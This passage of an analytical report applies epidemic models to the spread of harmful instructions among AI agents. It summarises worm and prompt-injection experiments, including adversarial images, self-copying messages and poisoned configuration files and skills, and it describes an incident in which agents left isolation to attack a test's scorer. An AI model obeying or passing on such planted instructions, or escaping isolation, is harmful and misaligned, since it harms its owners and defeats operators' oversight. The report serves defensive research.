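An average success rate can hide this. Suppose harmful instructions succeed on 20 per cent of handoffs, and an infected agent makes six handoffs before its reset. R0 appears to be 1.2, which gives a tolerable endemic share of 17 per cent. But the average would be the same if one instruction in four worked 80 per cent of the time and the others never worked. Each instruction that worked would then have an R0 of 4.8 and infect 79 per cent of the group. An attacker who tried eight different instructions would have a 90 per cent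 chance of finding at least one that worked.

Using several models can limit the damage, but the benefit may be small or absent. Suppose 100 agents run on four models in equal numbers, and an instruction takes over either every agent on a given model or none of them. One compromised model gives 25 faulty agents, which is within the limit of 33, but two give 50. If each model independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the group exceeds its limit about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single model. If each has a 25 per cent chance, the group exceeds its limit about 26 per cent of the time, which is no better than with a single model.

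Even this assumes that agents are compromised independently. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns wrong answers rather than infections. The paper proposes measuring how often the same attacks succeed against both models in a pair, which is the number a designer needs here.

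Varying the agents' instructions helps somewhat. In the paper's trading experiment, a fake headline made DeepSeek's model sell in every answer when all the agents had the same prompt. Giving the agents five different investor personalities reduced the share of sell answers to 67 per cent, and a similar change reduced it from 77 to 53 per cent for one of OpenAI's models. Both reduced shares are far above the one-third limit on faulty agents.

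### When one infected agent is too few

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe an infection that can spread but can't start from one agent, unlike those in the models so far. Their agents break into computers to start or recruit more agents, and some are lost in each period because operators detect them or their resources run out. If the agents work separately, growth depends only on how capable each one is. If they collaborate, a larger population succeeds more often, so it may grow while a smaller population of the same agents shrinks. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

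The population grows when its chance of success, p(N), exceeds a critical value, which is the fraction of agents lost per period divided by the number that each agent adds after a success. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls slightly each time the population doubles. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time and need 20 per cent to grow. The critical population is

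N_crit = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463,

where 0.035 is the gain from collaboration. A laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that it was safe at any size. The result is very sensitive to that gain, since doubling it to 0.07 would lower the critical population to about 86.

Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. They also assume that the fraction of agents lost stays constant, although a larger population might be easier to detect. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, so there is little data for estimating the gain.

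Infection by message could have a similar threshold if agents obeyed a harmful instruction only after hearing it from two infected peers. New infections would then grow with the square of the infected share, at a rate of βi²(1 − i). If β were six times γ, a large group with less than 21 per cent of its agents infected would recover, and a group with more would move towards 79 per cent. A protocol could start within its limit, with 25 faulty agents out of 100, and exceed it later. An experimenter who infected one agent at a time would conclude that the instruction did not spread.

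## Infection rates in populations of multimodal agents

Whether a group of agents stays under its fault limit depends on infection rates that can only be measured by experiment. Gu and colleagues ran the first large experiment in 2024, using multimodal agents, which read images as well as text. They put one harmful image into one agent's memory, and the agents passed it to each other in ordinary conversation until almost all of them were repeating a harmful sentence.

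### How the image travels

Each agent in the simulation ran on an open vision-language model, usually LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters. Each agent had a name, a personality, a record of its last three chats, and an album of ten images. In every round it chatted with a random partner, as either questioner or answerer.

The questioner began each chat by writing a short plan for choosing an image. A retrieval program then picked the image in the questioner's album that best matched the plan. The questioner asked a question about that image, and the answerer replied. Both agents stored the text of the chat, but only the answerer stored the image, so only a questioner could infect its partner.

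Gu and colleagues altered a normal picture so that the retrieval program would choose it regardless of the plan, which makes the image spread. They also altered it so that the model would respond to it with a fixed harmful sentence.

Simpler attacks failed in the same environment. A written instruction placed in one agent's chat history infected no agents, and neither did an image with instructions printed on it. Attacking one new agent per round with an attack that does not spread reached at most an eighth of the 256 agents after 32 rounds.

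### Three chances per round

In each round of the SIS model given earlier for these chats, a carrier misbehaves with probability α and recovers with probability γ, and a questioner carrying the image infects a clean answerer with probability β. R0 is β/(2γ), and the share of carriers, c, stays below one third if β is less than 3γ. The share of agents misbehaving is αc.

Gu and colleagues checked the equation by simulating the three chances for 16,384 agents, without running any language models, and the simulated curves matched it. With an α of 0.95, a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.1, R0 is 4, so carriers settle at 75 per cent of the group and misbehaving agents at about 71 per cent. Keeping carriers below one third would require raising γ, the recovery chance per round, from 10 per cent to more than 27 per cent.

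In the runs with real models, they measured β as the rate at which the retrieval program picked the harmful image from a carrier's album. They measured α as that rate multiplied by the chance that the model then produced the harmful sentence. They gave no measured value for γ and argued only that it depends on album length, because an agent with a short album discards the image sooner.

### What happened to 256 agents

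The main runs started with one carrier among 256 agents. Gu and colleagues tried four versions of the image and two styles of conversation, one with short replies and one with longer role-play. With short replies, as mentioned earlier, 14 per cent of the agents were misbehaving in round 8 and about 91 per cent in round 16. The share reached 99 per cent in round 24. The image spread slightly more slowly in the longer conversations, where the shares in the same rounds were 10–12 per cent, 81–87 per cent and 98–99 per cent.

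That is close to the fastest spread the pairing allows. If every attempt succeeded and no agent recovered, 83 per cent of agents would be infected in round 16, according to a round-by-round calculation. In the runs with short replies, the share of agents ever infected was the same for all four versions of the image in each round reported. This suggests that nearly every attempt succeeded and that only the random pairing limited the speed of the spread.

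Randomly flipping, resizing or compressing the images in transit didn't stop the simulated outbreak either. The share of agents misbehaving climbed to around 90 per cent and then fluctuated. The attackers had prepared the image for such changes and had altered it more heavily.

Gu and colleagues started the best-known run, of about a million agents, with 1,024 carriers to save computing time. They used the same starting share, about one agent in 1,000, in two smaller groups, with 16 carriers among 16,384 agents and 128 among 131,072. In round 22, between 95 and 96 per cent of the agents in each group were misbehaving. The equation predicts this similarity because it depends on the starting share, not the size of the group.

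### Why a short memory is a weak cure

A carrier in this simulation recovers only when newer images push the harmful one out of its album. It receives a new image when it answers, which happens in about half of its rounds, so ten new images take about 20 rounds to arrive. Most agents caught the harmful image after round 8, so the figures for round 24 are weak evidence about recovery. An album of two images is a better test, because two new images take only about four rounds to arrive.

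If recovery happened at a constant rate, γ would be about one quarter. With a β of 0.9, R0 would be 1.8 and the share of carriers would settle at 44 per cent. Even if every attempt succeeded, it would settle at 50 per cent.

In round 16, between 44 and 56 per cent of the simulated agents with an album of two were misbehaving, compared with 78–90 per cent of those with an album of ten. The share among agents with the smaller album kept rising and reached 90 per cent in about round 23, so the smaller album delayed the outbreak by several rounds but did not contain it.

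The constant-rate equation fails here because it assumes that trying to infect an already infected agent has no effect. Each new copy of the infectious image takes the newest place in the agent's album, so the agent must then receive a full set of clean images before it recovers. Once the image is common, agents usually receive another copy before the old one drops out.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. It is not a result from any of the experiments, and it assumes a large group in which β is the same for every carrier. An agent with room for B images is clean only if the last B images it received were all clean. Each image it receives is harmful with chance βc, because its partner has to be a carrier and the retrieval program has to pick the harmful image. The share of carriers therefore settles where

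c = 1 − (1 − βc)^B.

For a β of 0.9 and an album of two, the equation becomes 1 = 1.8 − 0.81c, so c is about 99 per cent. The first carrier infects 1.8 others on average, as it does under constant recovery. It keeps the image until it has answered twice, during which it asks roughly two questions, each with a 0.9 chance of passing the image on. In general, R0 is βB.

| Images in album | β | R0 | Carriers, constant recovery | Carriers, with restarts |
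|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 17% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 44% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 17% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 67% | 97% |

The simulations with an album of two agree with the last column much better than with the one before it, though infection spread slightly faster in them than calculated. Starting from one carrier among 256 agents, with every attempt succeeding, the calculation gives an infection rate of 28 per cent in round 16 and passes 90 per cent in round 25. Chance in the first few rounds, when only a handful of agents carry the image, could account for the difference.

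The rule that β must be less than 3γ is therefore too lenient for this kind of memory. Setting c to one third in the new equation gives a maximum β of about 0.55 for an album of two and 0.12 for an album of ten. The corresponding limits on R0 are 1.10 and 1.19, instead of 1.5. A full reset avoids this problem because it removes every copy at once.

If each agent's album held only one image, R0 would equal β, which cannot exceed one, so the infection would die out unless every attempt succeeded. But an agent that remembers only one image may not be very useful.

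Very long albums can also hinder the spread of the harmful image. With one version of the image, 88 per cent of agents with albums of six images were misbehaving in round 16, compared with 78 per cent of those with albums of ten. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of harmless images competing with the harmful one for retrieval. For the other versions, the difference was very small.

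### Carriers that behave normally

Some attacks failed, mostly when the attackers had altered the picture very little. Gu and colleagues examined three such cases among 256 agents. The share of misbehaving agents rose very slowly in one, rose and then suddenly dropped in another, and stayed low throughout in the third.

In all three, β stayed high, so carriers kept passing the image to their partners, but α fell and the carriers stopped producing the harmful sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest that the conversations had drifted away from the ones they had prepared the image for. An operator who counted only harmful outputs would have thought the outbreak was ending while the number of carriers grew.

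Some of the fall came from strict scoring. An agent counted as infected only if it repeated the target sentence exactly, and many carriers changed a few words or added something irrelevant. When Gu and colleagues also counted similar sentences, they found more infected agents in the same three cases.

It's unclear whether a silent carrier should count toward a consensus protocol's fault limit. One argument against counting it is that the Byzantine limit concerns participants that break the rules, and a carrier that votes correctly doesn't harm the vote. Passing the image on doesn't break the rules of the chat either, since the agent is supposed to show its partner whatever the retrieval program selects. On this view, only αc has to stay below one third. If α were 0.5, up to two thirds of the group could be carriers, which under constant recovery would allow an R0 of up to 3.

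This reasoning is risky when a decision takes several rounds. Suppose half of the group are carriers and each misbehaves in half of its rounds, independently of the others. Only a quarter of the group misbehaves in any one round, which is within the limit. But over four rounds, 94 per cent of the carriers, or 47 per cent of the group, misbehave at least once. If signed votes from all four rounds remain valid, all of these agents count towards the limit.

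The carriers may not act independently either. They hold the same image and often run on the same model, so a change of topic that stopped most of them from misbehaving could be followed by another that makes them misbehave together. None of the three failed cases shows this happening, but a designer has no reason to rule it out, and an attacker might prefer an image that has no visible effect until a vote begins. It is safer to compare the limit with c, the share of carriers, though this will sometimes be too cautious. The published figures for misbehaving agents are only lower bounds on c.

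### Other models and later reruns

The attack succeeded when Gu and colleagues repeated it on a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 and on a different model, InstructBLIP. They also built a group in which half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and prepared one image to work on both. Almost all the agents of both kinds were infected by the end of the run, so mixing models did not protect the group from an attacker who knew which models it used.

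Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cowpox* that the harmful image spread less well in a broader mixture of agents than in a uniform group. They gave each agent one of two models and one of two retrieval programs at random, but did not test which kind of variety reduced the spread. Variety in retrieval programs is a plausible cause, because β depends on the program retrieving the harmful image.

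*Cowpox* and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* both propose ways to cure infected agents, and both include runs of the original attack without a defence for comparison. The groups had 128 agents with albums of ten images, and the runs lasted 64 rounds.

| Source | Model | Agents | Misbehaving in round 16 | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 256 | 81–91% | 98–99% in round 24 |
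| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 128 | 34–63% | 94–99% in round 50 |
| *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* | LLaVA-1.5 | 128 | 100% | 100% at the peak |
| *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* | InternVL2 | 128 | 91% | 92% at the peak |
| *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* | Qwen2-VL | 128 | 89% | 91% at the peak |

The three sources agree on the final infection rate but not on how fast the infection spreads. It spread quickly in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* because the runs started with four carriers instead of one. It spread more slowly in *Cowpox* than in the runs of Gu and colleagues, although *Cowpox* used half as many agents. If every attempt succeeded, an infection starting from one carrier would reach about 93 per cent of 128 agents in round 16, so many attempts in *Cowpox* probably failed.

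An album of ten replaces its contents in about 20 rounds, so by round 50 the agents had had ample time to forget. At least 94 per cent of them were still misbehaving, whereas a constant recovery rate would have held the share at or below 90 per cent.

Both sets of reruns contain errors that make their details less reliable. In two of the four undefended runs in *Cowpox*, the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 is larger than the share that had ever been infected, which is impossible. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, the figures for InstructBLIP and InternVL2 match to two decimal places, both with and without a defence. One set is presumably a copy of the other, so the table above omits InstructBLIP.

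### How far the numbers carry over

All of these runs used the same kind of simulated environment, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ in systems where agents follow other procedures. Three features of the environment help the image spread.

Every agent must talk to a random partner in every round, and an answerer always stores the image it is shown. The infection would have fewer chances to spread if agents could decline images or talked only to a few colleagues.

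The agents also receive images only from one another during the run, so once most are carriers, few clean images are left to push the harmful one out of their albums. Agents that also took pictures or read web pages would lose it sooner. By the same calculation as before, an album of ten with a β of 0.9 would need about seven clean images from outside for every image from another agent to keep the share of carriers below one third. Chatting less often would not change the final share, because agents would spread and lose the image more slowly in the same proportion.

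The attackers had full access to the agents' model and retrieval program when they prepared the image. This is realistic for a group built on open models, but much less so when a company keeps its model's weights private. In most runs, every agent had the same model, which Wu and colleagues say made the group more vulnerable.

The transmission rates are weak evidence about current frontier models, because LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023 and even the newer models in the reruns have only seven or eight billion parameters. The models did have some protection, since LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters gave a harmful response to only 28 of 574 harmful prompts put to it directly. The effect of a short memory will probably carry over better, because it comes from the way the album replaces its contents and would apply to any agent that recovers only when newer material displaces the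 old.

The agents in these experiments did not have to agree on anything. An infected agent repeated a fixed sentence or, in one test, produced a command that a program could have executed. Treating every such agent as a Byzantine voter is a cautious assumption, and none of these studies tested whether the image could also control how an agent votes.

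## Infection rates for messages, email and configuration files

In Gu and colleagues' simulation, a written instruction infected no agents, and only the specially altered image spread. Later experiments found text that does spread, and researchers have tested it in email assistants, simulated towns, personal agents and a live platform inside Microsoft. They define infection differently, so percentages from different studies can't be compared directly.

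### Email assistants and simulated towns

Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), targeted assistants that look up old emails to help write new ones. An assistant that retrieved a poisoned email could copy the harmful instruction into its outgoing mail, which carried it to other people's assistants. *AgentWorm* describes these assistants as simplified and the test environment as a toy. It also notes that the spread stops once the assistant no longer retrieves the poisoned email, so recovery is a kind of forgetting, as it was for the agents with image albums.

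Lee and Tiwari tested their self-copying instruction in towns of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o. One agent was infected at the start, and the agents talked in random pairs. Infecting the whole town took an average of 4.7 turns with 10 agents, 6.3 with 20, and roughly 7, 10 and 11 with 30, 40 and 50.

Those times imply that the instruction almost never failed in the smaller towns. If every agent talks to another in every turn, and every conversation with an infected agent infects the other agent, the expected time to full infection is 4.7 turns for 10 agents and 6.1 for 20. For 50 agents it is about 8, so some attempts in the largest towns probably failed. Lee and Tiwari remark that infection takes proportionally less time in larger towns. The SI model predicts this, because the time to full infection grows with the logarithm of the population.

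At that speed, a small group exceeds its fault limit almost immediately. A group of ten tolerates only three faulty agents, but in the same calculation four are infected after two turns in eight cases out of nine.

Whether the infection lasted depended on the agents' memory. Before each reply, a program retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, with importance scored by a language model. GPT-4o rated the harmful instruction's importance 1.94 out of 10 on average, so other memories displaced it and the infection died out after about three turns. The version that took over every town also manipulated the rating, which rose to 10. The towns, the model and the way agents met were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how long an agent kept the instruction in use.

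### Infection through a configuration file

An instruction stays in use much longer in a configuration file than in a conversation. *AgentWorm* tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal agent on its owner's computer and had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The agent can run commands, edit files and post on messaging platforms. It loads a few plain-text files at the start of every session and treats their contents as standing instructions, so an attacker who gets text into one of them gives the agent a new rule.

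The researchers tried three routes from an infected agent to a clean one:

- The infected agent posts a link to a web page, and the other agent reads the page.
- It recommends an add-on, called a skill, from a public marketplace, and the other agent installs it.
- It sends the instruction directly as a message.

A trial counted as an infection only if the harmful text was in the victim's configuration file, the text ran after a restart, and the victim passed it on when somebody sent a routine message in a new channel. The researchers combined each route with three kinds of harmful task and five language models, and ran 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. They restored the environment before every trial. Each trial allowed up to three attempts to infect the victim, and each attempt was a conversation of up to eight turns.

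Overall, 63 per cent of trials ended in infection.

| Model | Infected at first attempt | Infected within three attempts | Passed the instruction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

Repeated attempts infected fewer agents than independent attempts would have. If each attempt had an independent 48 per cent chance of success, three would infect 86 per cent of GLM-5 agents, but the actual figure was 56 per cent. An agent that resisted once usually resisted again. Part of the reason is that the figures pool nine combinations of route and task, and a model refused some far more often than others. In an epidemic model, a second message to the same agent is therefore less likely to cause an infection than a first message to a new one.

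The last column is higher than the one before it because some agents passed the instruction on without meeting the full definition of infection. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the harmful command after a restart but still recommended the instruction to other agents. The paper calls such agents asymptomatic carriers. An estimate of R0 should include them, so the relevant probability for Kimi-K2.5 is closer to 55 than 40 per cent.

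The route affected success more than the task did. Skills succeeded in 82 per cent of trials, direct messages in 55 and web links in 51. Skills succeeded against four of the five models in 87 to 91 per cent of trials, including two that resisted most web links and direct messages. GLM-5 adopted one task from a direct message in 62 per cent of trials and another in only 16 per cent, so the paper goes too far in concluding that success doesn't depend on the task at all.

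A skill or a web page gives defenders one place to act. If the marketplace removed the skill, every infected agent's recommendation of it would stop working at once. Direct messages have no such central point.

### How a message wears out

When an agent passes on a link or a skill name, the next victim fetches exactly the same text, but when it passes on the instruction itself, a language model has to write the text out again, and small changes accumulate. In the direct messages, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the request to change the configuration file became vaguer.

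To measure the effect, the researchers started 90 chains, 30 for each route, and followed each for up to five handoffs.

| Route | Success per handoff | Average handoffs completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 96% | 4.8 |
| Web link | 86% | 4.1 |
| Direct message | 74% | 3.0 |

The two columns don't quite fit a constant chance of success. If each handoff had a 74 per cent chance, a chain limited to five handoffs would complete only 2.2 on average. Either the early handoffs succeeded more often than the later ones, as they would with gradual wear, or the two figures were counted differently.

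An infection can exceed the fault limit even if its message stops working after three handoffs, because each infected agent can infect several others. Suppose one agent in a group of 100 is infected, each infected agent sends the message to five others with a 74 per cent success rate, and the message becomes useless after the third handoff. Allowing for messages that reach agents already infected, about 46 agents would be infected by then, while the group tolerates 33. Degradation of the message could stop a text-only infection from crossing a very large population, but a committee of 100 is too small for this to protect it.

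### What lowers the chance of infection

The same paper tested several defences on four of the five models. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 65 per cent of trials. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55 per cent, and telling the agent to treat outside text as data lowered it to 53 per cent. A rule against changing the configuration file at another agent's request lowered it to 37 per cent. This rule was in the same file as the harmful one, and when the two conflicted, the model often followed the one with more concrete steps.

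Restricting which commands the agent could run gave a success rate of zero, but only because a trial had to include a successful command to count as a success. The share of agents that passed the instruction on fell only from 76 to 70 per cent. An operator who relied on the success rate would think that R0 had fallen to zero, when it had fallen by less than a tenth.

The researchers recorded no infections under any route, task or model when the agent's tools ran in a sealed container, or sandbox. Changes to files disappear when the session ends, so the harmful rule never reached the real configuration file. They tested for onward spread in a fresh channel, though, so this result doesn't rule out an agent relaying a message within the conversation where it received it. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files they found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. Many were templates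 or backups, and only 14 of the configurations collected came from active deployments, so the true rate of use is uncertain.

The infection rate also depends on the framework. An adapted skill infected MiniMax-M2.5 in 57 per cent of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design, compared with 91 per cent on OpenClaw. Hermes scans skills before installing them and loads their full text only when the agent needs it.

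All these agents had to be persuaded, but attacks can also spread through software flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm, driven by a language model, that used such flaws to copy itself to 61.8 per cent of a 33-machine network in seven days on average.

### From success rates to a projected outbreak

*AgentWorm* puts its success rates into the SIS model to estimate how the infection would spread across 40,000 OpenClaw agents. It assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle and that operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. Neither number comes from an experiment, and no agent removed the infection by itself in the restart test.

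When nearly all other agents are clean, the number of new infections one infected agent causes per cycle is its five contacts times the success rate, or 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. The paper's graphs label these figures R0, but the threshold depends on the ratio of transmission to recovery.

The researchers convert the infection rates (2.0 per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5) and the clean-up rate (0.05) to continuous rates before dividing them, because the SIS equation lets a newly infected agent infect others immediately. If each infected agent adds two infections per cycle, the number of infected agents triples, which corresponds to a continuous rate of ln 3, or 1.10. Clean-up of 5 per cent per cycle corresponds to 0.051. The ratio of infection to clean-up is then about 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 40 and 84 without the conversion.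 Both converted ratios are far above the epidemic threshold of 1, and the endemic shares are 95 and 97 per cent.

The growth figure still affects how fast an infection spreads. With these rates, one infected agent in a population of 40,000 leads to a third being infected after about 6 cycles if all agents run on MiniMax-M2.5, and after 9 or 10 if they run on Kimi-K2.5. In a group of 100, the times are about 2.5 and 4 cycles. The paper says in one place that almost all MiniMax-M2.5 agents would be infected within five cycles, but its equation gives only about 7 per cent by then. Elsewhere it gives seven to eight cycles, which agrees with the equation. A cycle is an abstract round of contacts, so these times can't be converted into hours.

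The endemic share depends far more on the assumed clean-up time than on the number of contacts. Even with only one contact per cycle, the average success rate of 63 per cent gives a ratio of about 9.5 and an endemic share of about 90 per cent, because an agent that stays infected for 20 cycles has many chances to infect another.

An outbreak would probably spread more slowly in practice. The researchers say that other traffic in a real channel would make the harmful message less prominent, and that people might notice an odd request to change a configuration file. Platforms also limit or filter messages. The projection assumes that every agent runs the same model and has the same number of contacts, and its success rates include up to three attempts per contact. With first attempts only, Kimi-K2.5 would cause 1.1 new infections per cycle instead of 2.0. But counting agents that pass the instruction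 on without running it would raise the figure to about 2.75.

### Inheriting another agent's plan

An agent can pick up a harmful course of action from another agent without any attacker being involved. Wu and colleagues at Tencent, whose epidemic model appeared earlier, measured how often this happens when one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, such as a software release or a medical privacy decision, each with a forbidden shortcut. A modified model with weakened safeguards worked on each task until it proposed the forbidden action. They froze the history at that point, gave it to a second model as if it were that model's own earlier work, and told it to continue. A protected log recorded whether the second model carried out the forbidden action. The same models also did a normal version of each task and, separately, received the harmful request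 directly, without any history.

The last two columns show how many handoffs an infected agent would have to make before recovering (its fan-out) for R0 to reach 1 and 1.5. R0 is the fan-out times the chance of adoption, so each figure is the target R0 divided by that chance. Harm after inheriting a plan is used as a proxy for adoption.

| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting a plan | Fan-out for R0 = 1 | Fan-out for R0 = 1.5 |
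|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 1.18 | 1.76 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 1.82 | 2.73 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 2.50 | 3.75 |

If the stand-in is fair, two handoffs are enough to sustain an infection among agents running on any of the first three models, and four are enough to push the infected share past one third for any of the four. The researchers tested a version of GPT-5.5 through a third party, using a slightly different format, and it carried out the harm in 53 per cent of its valid handoffs.

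The gap between harm in normal tasks and harm after inheriting a plan matters most for a fault limit. In a large enough group, an agent will occasionally start a forbidden shortcut even if each one almost never does. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of starting one, at least one agent will do so in about 70 per cent of cases. The outcome then depends on how the other agents treat its plan, which a safety test on normal tasks does not measure.

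The fan-outs are given to two decimal places but are much less certain than that. Each model faced each scenario once, so the 40 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash is 8 cases out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 64 per cent. The fan-out for an R0 of 1 could therefore be as low as 1.6 or as high as 5. The log also recorded only harm that an agent carried out, not whether it passed the plan on, and an agent might do either without the other.

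The infection rate also depends on what the next agent receives. With shortened histories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm, though often because it ran out of time or left the task unfinished. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. All six harmful cases were among the 22 in which the shortened history still contained a complete proposed action; the other 38 histories ended in the middle of text or reasoning. At its average rate of 10 per cent, an agent would need 10 handoffs instead of 2.5 for R0 to reach 1. A team whose agents exchange short summaries may therefore be safer than one whose agents hand over whole working histories, although nobody has tested this directly.

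Wu and colleagues measured one handoff at a time. They didn't observe any agent adopting a plan and then passing it to a third.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack that prompted the Tencent paper involved far more agents than any of these experiments. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR and Redwood found roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

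Seven hundred out of 1,200 agents is 58 per cent, well above the one third that a consensus protocol tolerates. R0 cannot be calculated from that share alone, because the same share fits an endemic infection with an R0 of 2.4, a single wave with an R0 of 1.5 among agents that become immune, or no transmission at all, if each agent independently had a 58 per cent chance of joining.

The third possibility can't be dismissed, because the agents were taking part in the same evaluation. METR's August 2026 report concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked, and an agent can have that motive without hearing about it from anyone. Besides the explanations in the background section, Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have found the board through information already on the public web. The agents may also have had a hidden channel between them, but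 nobody has established that one existed.

The 58 per cent figure also covers only the 1,200 agents that used the board, all of which had already broken the rule meant to keep them apart. If other agents ran the same test and never found the board, the share of the whole population that joined was lower. To show contagion, investigators would need to know which messages each agent had read before it joined, and how often similar agents joined without having read any.

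Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents and found that one common tool, by default, put separate test runs on a shared network. They sent three freshly generated markers from one run to another, and all three arrived. Another tool gave each run its own network, which blocked the transfer. Wu and colleagues supplied the address themselves and used no language model, so the probe showed that a path existed but did not test whether an agent would find it.

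### A live platform at Microsoft

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports an instruction passing from one agent to the next. The researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, had been posting, trading and messaging on behalf of employees for weeks. The agents became active on their own every few minutes.

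In one test, the attacker sent a single message to one agent in a group of six, asking it to reveal private data about its owner's wallet and forward the request to another agent. All six agents complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 language-model calls, until the agents reached their action limits.

Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so the infection spread in a line with a fan-out of 1, and because every agent complied, R0 was also 1. All six agents complied, but the sample is small, and a true success rate of 61 per cent would still produce this result about one time in twenty. Even so, a group of six tolerates only one faulty member, so the second agent to comply would have exceeded its limit.

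Another test spread a false claim instead of an instruction. The attacker persuaded one agent to post that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the original poster. Some agents invented supporting evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. These agents weren't infected in the sense used for the worms, because nobody had told most of them to do anything. But if the group had voted on whether to expel the accused agent, votes based on invented evidence would still have been wrong, and the 42 commenters were up to two fifths of the platform's agents.

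A third attack used three fake accounts that vouched for one another. One of the agents they deceived added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, the same kind of change that *AgentWorm* tested in the laboratory.

Microsoft Research also saw a small fraction of agents adopt security-related behaviour that limited how far attacks spread. It presents these attacks as case studies and gives no success rate for use in an epidemic model. Its earlier tests in a simulated marketplace suggest that such a rate would vary widely by model. In those tests, smaller models such as GPT-4o were significantly vulnerable to prompt injection, while Microsoft Research later described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "nearly immune".

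### Measured success, assumed contact

Of the quantities that make up R0, only the chance that a contact causes infection has a reasonable basis in these experiments. The number of contacts and the length of an infection came from the researchers' designs or assumptions.

| Study | Result per contact | Contacts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Tiwari | Nearly every conversation infected in small towns | Random pairs, by design | Depended on the memory program |
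| *AgentWorm* | 40–84% by model, within three attempts | Five per cycle, assumed | 5% per cycle, assumed |
| Wu and colleagues | 40–95% harm after one handoff | Not measured | Not measured |
| Microsoft Research | 6 of 6 agents | One forward each, set by the message | Action limits ended the run |

The missing quantities, contact rate and duration of infection, vary more than the chance of infection per contact. Replacing the most vulnerable model in *AgentWorm* with the most resistant one roughly halves that chance. An agent that contacts five others per cycle and stays infected for 20 cycles makes 100 contacts, but only two if an operator resets it after the second. At Kimi-K2.5's infection rate of 40 per cent per contact, R0 is 40 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

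Contact between agents is also easier to observe than their susceptibility. An operator who keeps message logs can count how many other agents each one reaches in an hour and see which of them read the message. Wu and colleagues recommend a population-wide experiment that would track a spreading plan this way, recording which session read which fragment and what it then wrote or did. Such a record could also distinguish agents that caught a plan from those that arrived at it alone, which the 58 per cent figure from the Hugging Face attack does not.

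## Recovery rates and whether the measured numbers keep the share below a third

Researchers have measured how agents catch an infection much more carefully than how they lose it. An agent can recover when the harmful content drops out of its memory, its session restarts, an operator cleans it, it corrects itself, or another agent passes it a cure. Most experiments show only whether an agent recovered, not how long it took, so researchers usually assume a value for the recovery rate γ.

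### When nobody intervenes

Forgetting ended the weaker version of Lee and Tiwari's infection, but not Gu and colleagues' outbreak, in which agents kept receiving new copies of the harmful image. *Cowpox* varied the album size from 5 to 15 images in groups that also had a cure. It explains that an agent with a short album loses the harmful image sooner, but also loses the cure and can catch the infection again.

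A restart clears an agent's conversation but not its files, which is why the instruction in *AgentWorm* survived five restarts in all 90 trials. If those 450 restarts were independent, the removal rate is probably below 0.7 per cent per restart. The agents carried out the harmful command after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on the route of infection. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another attack that also survives restarts through a file that the agent loads automatically.

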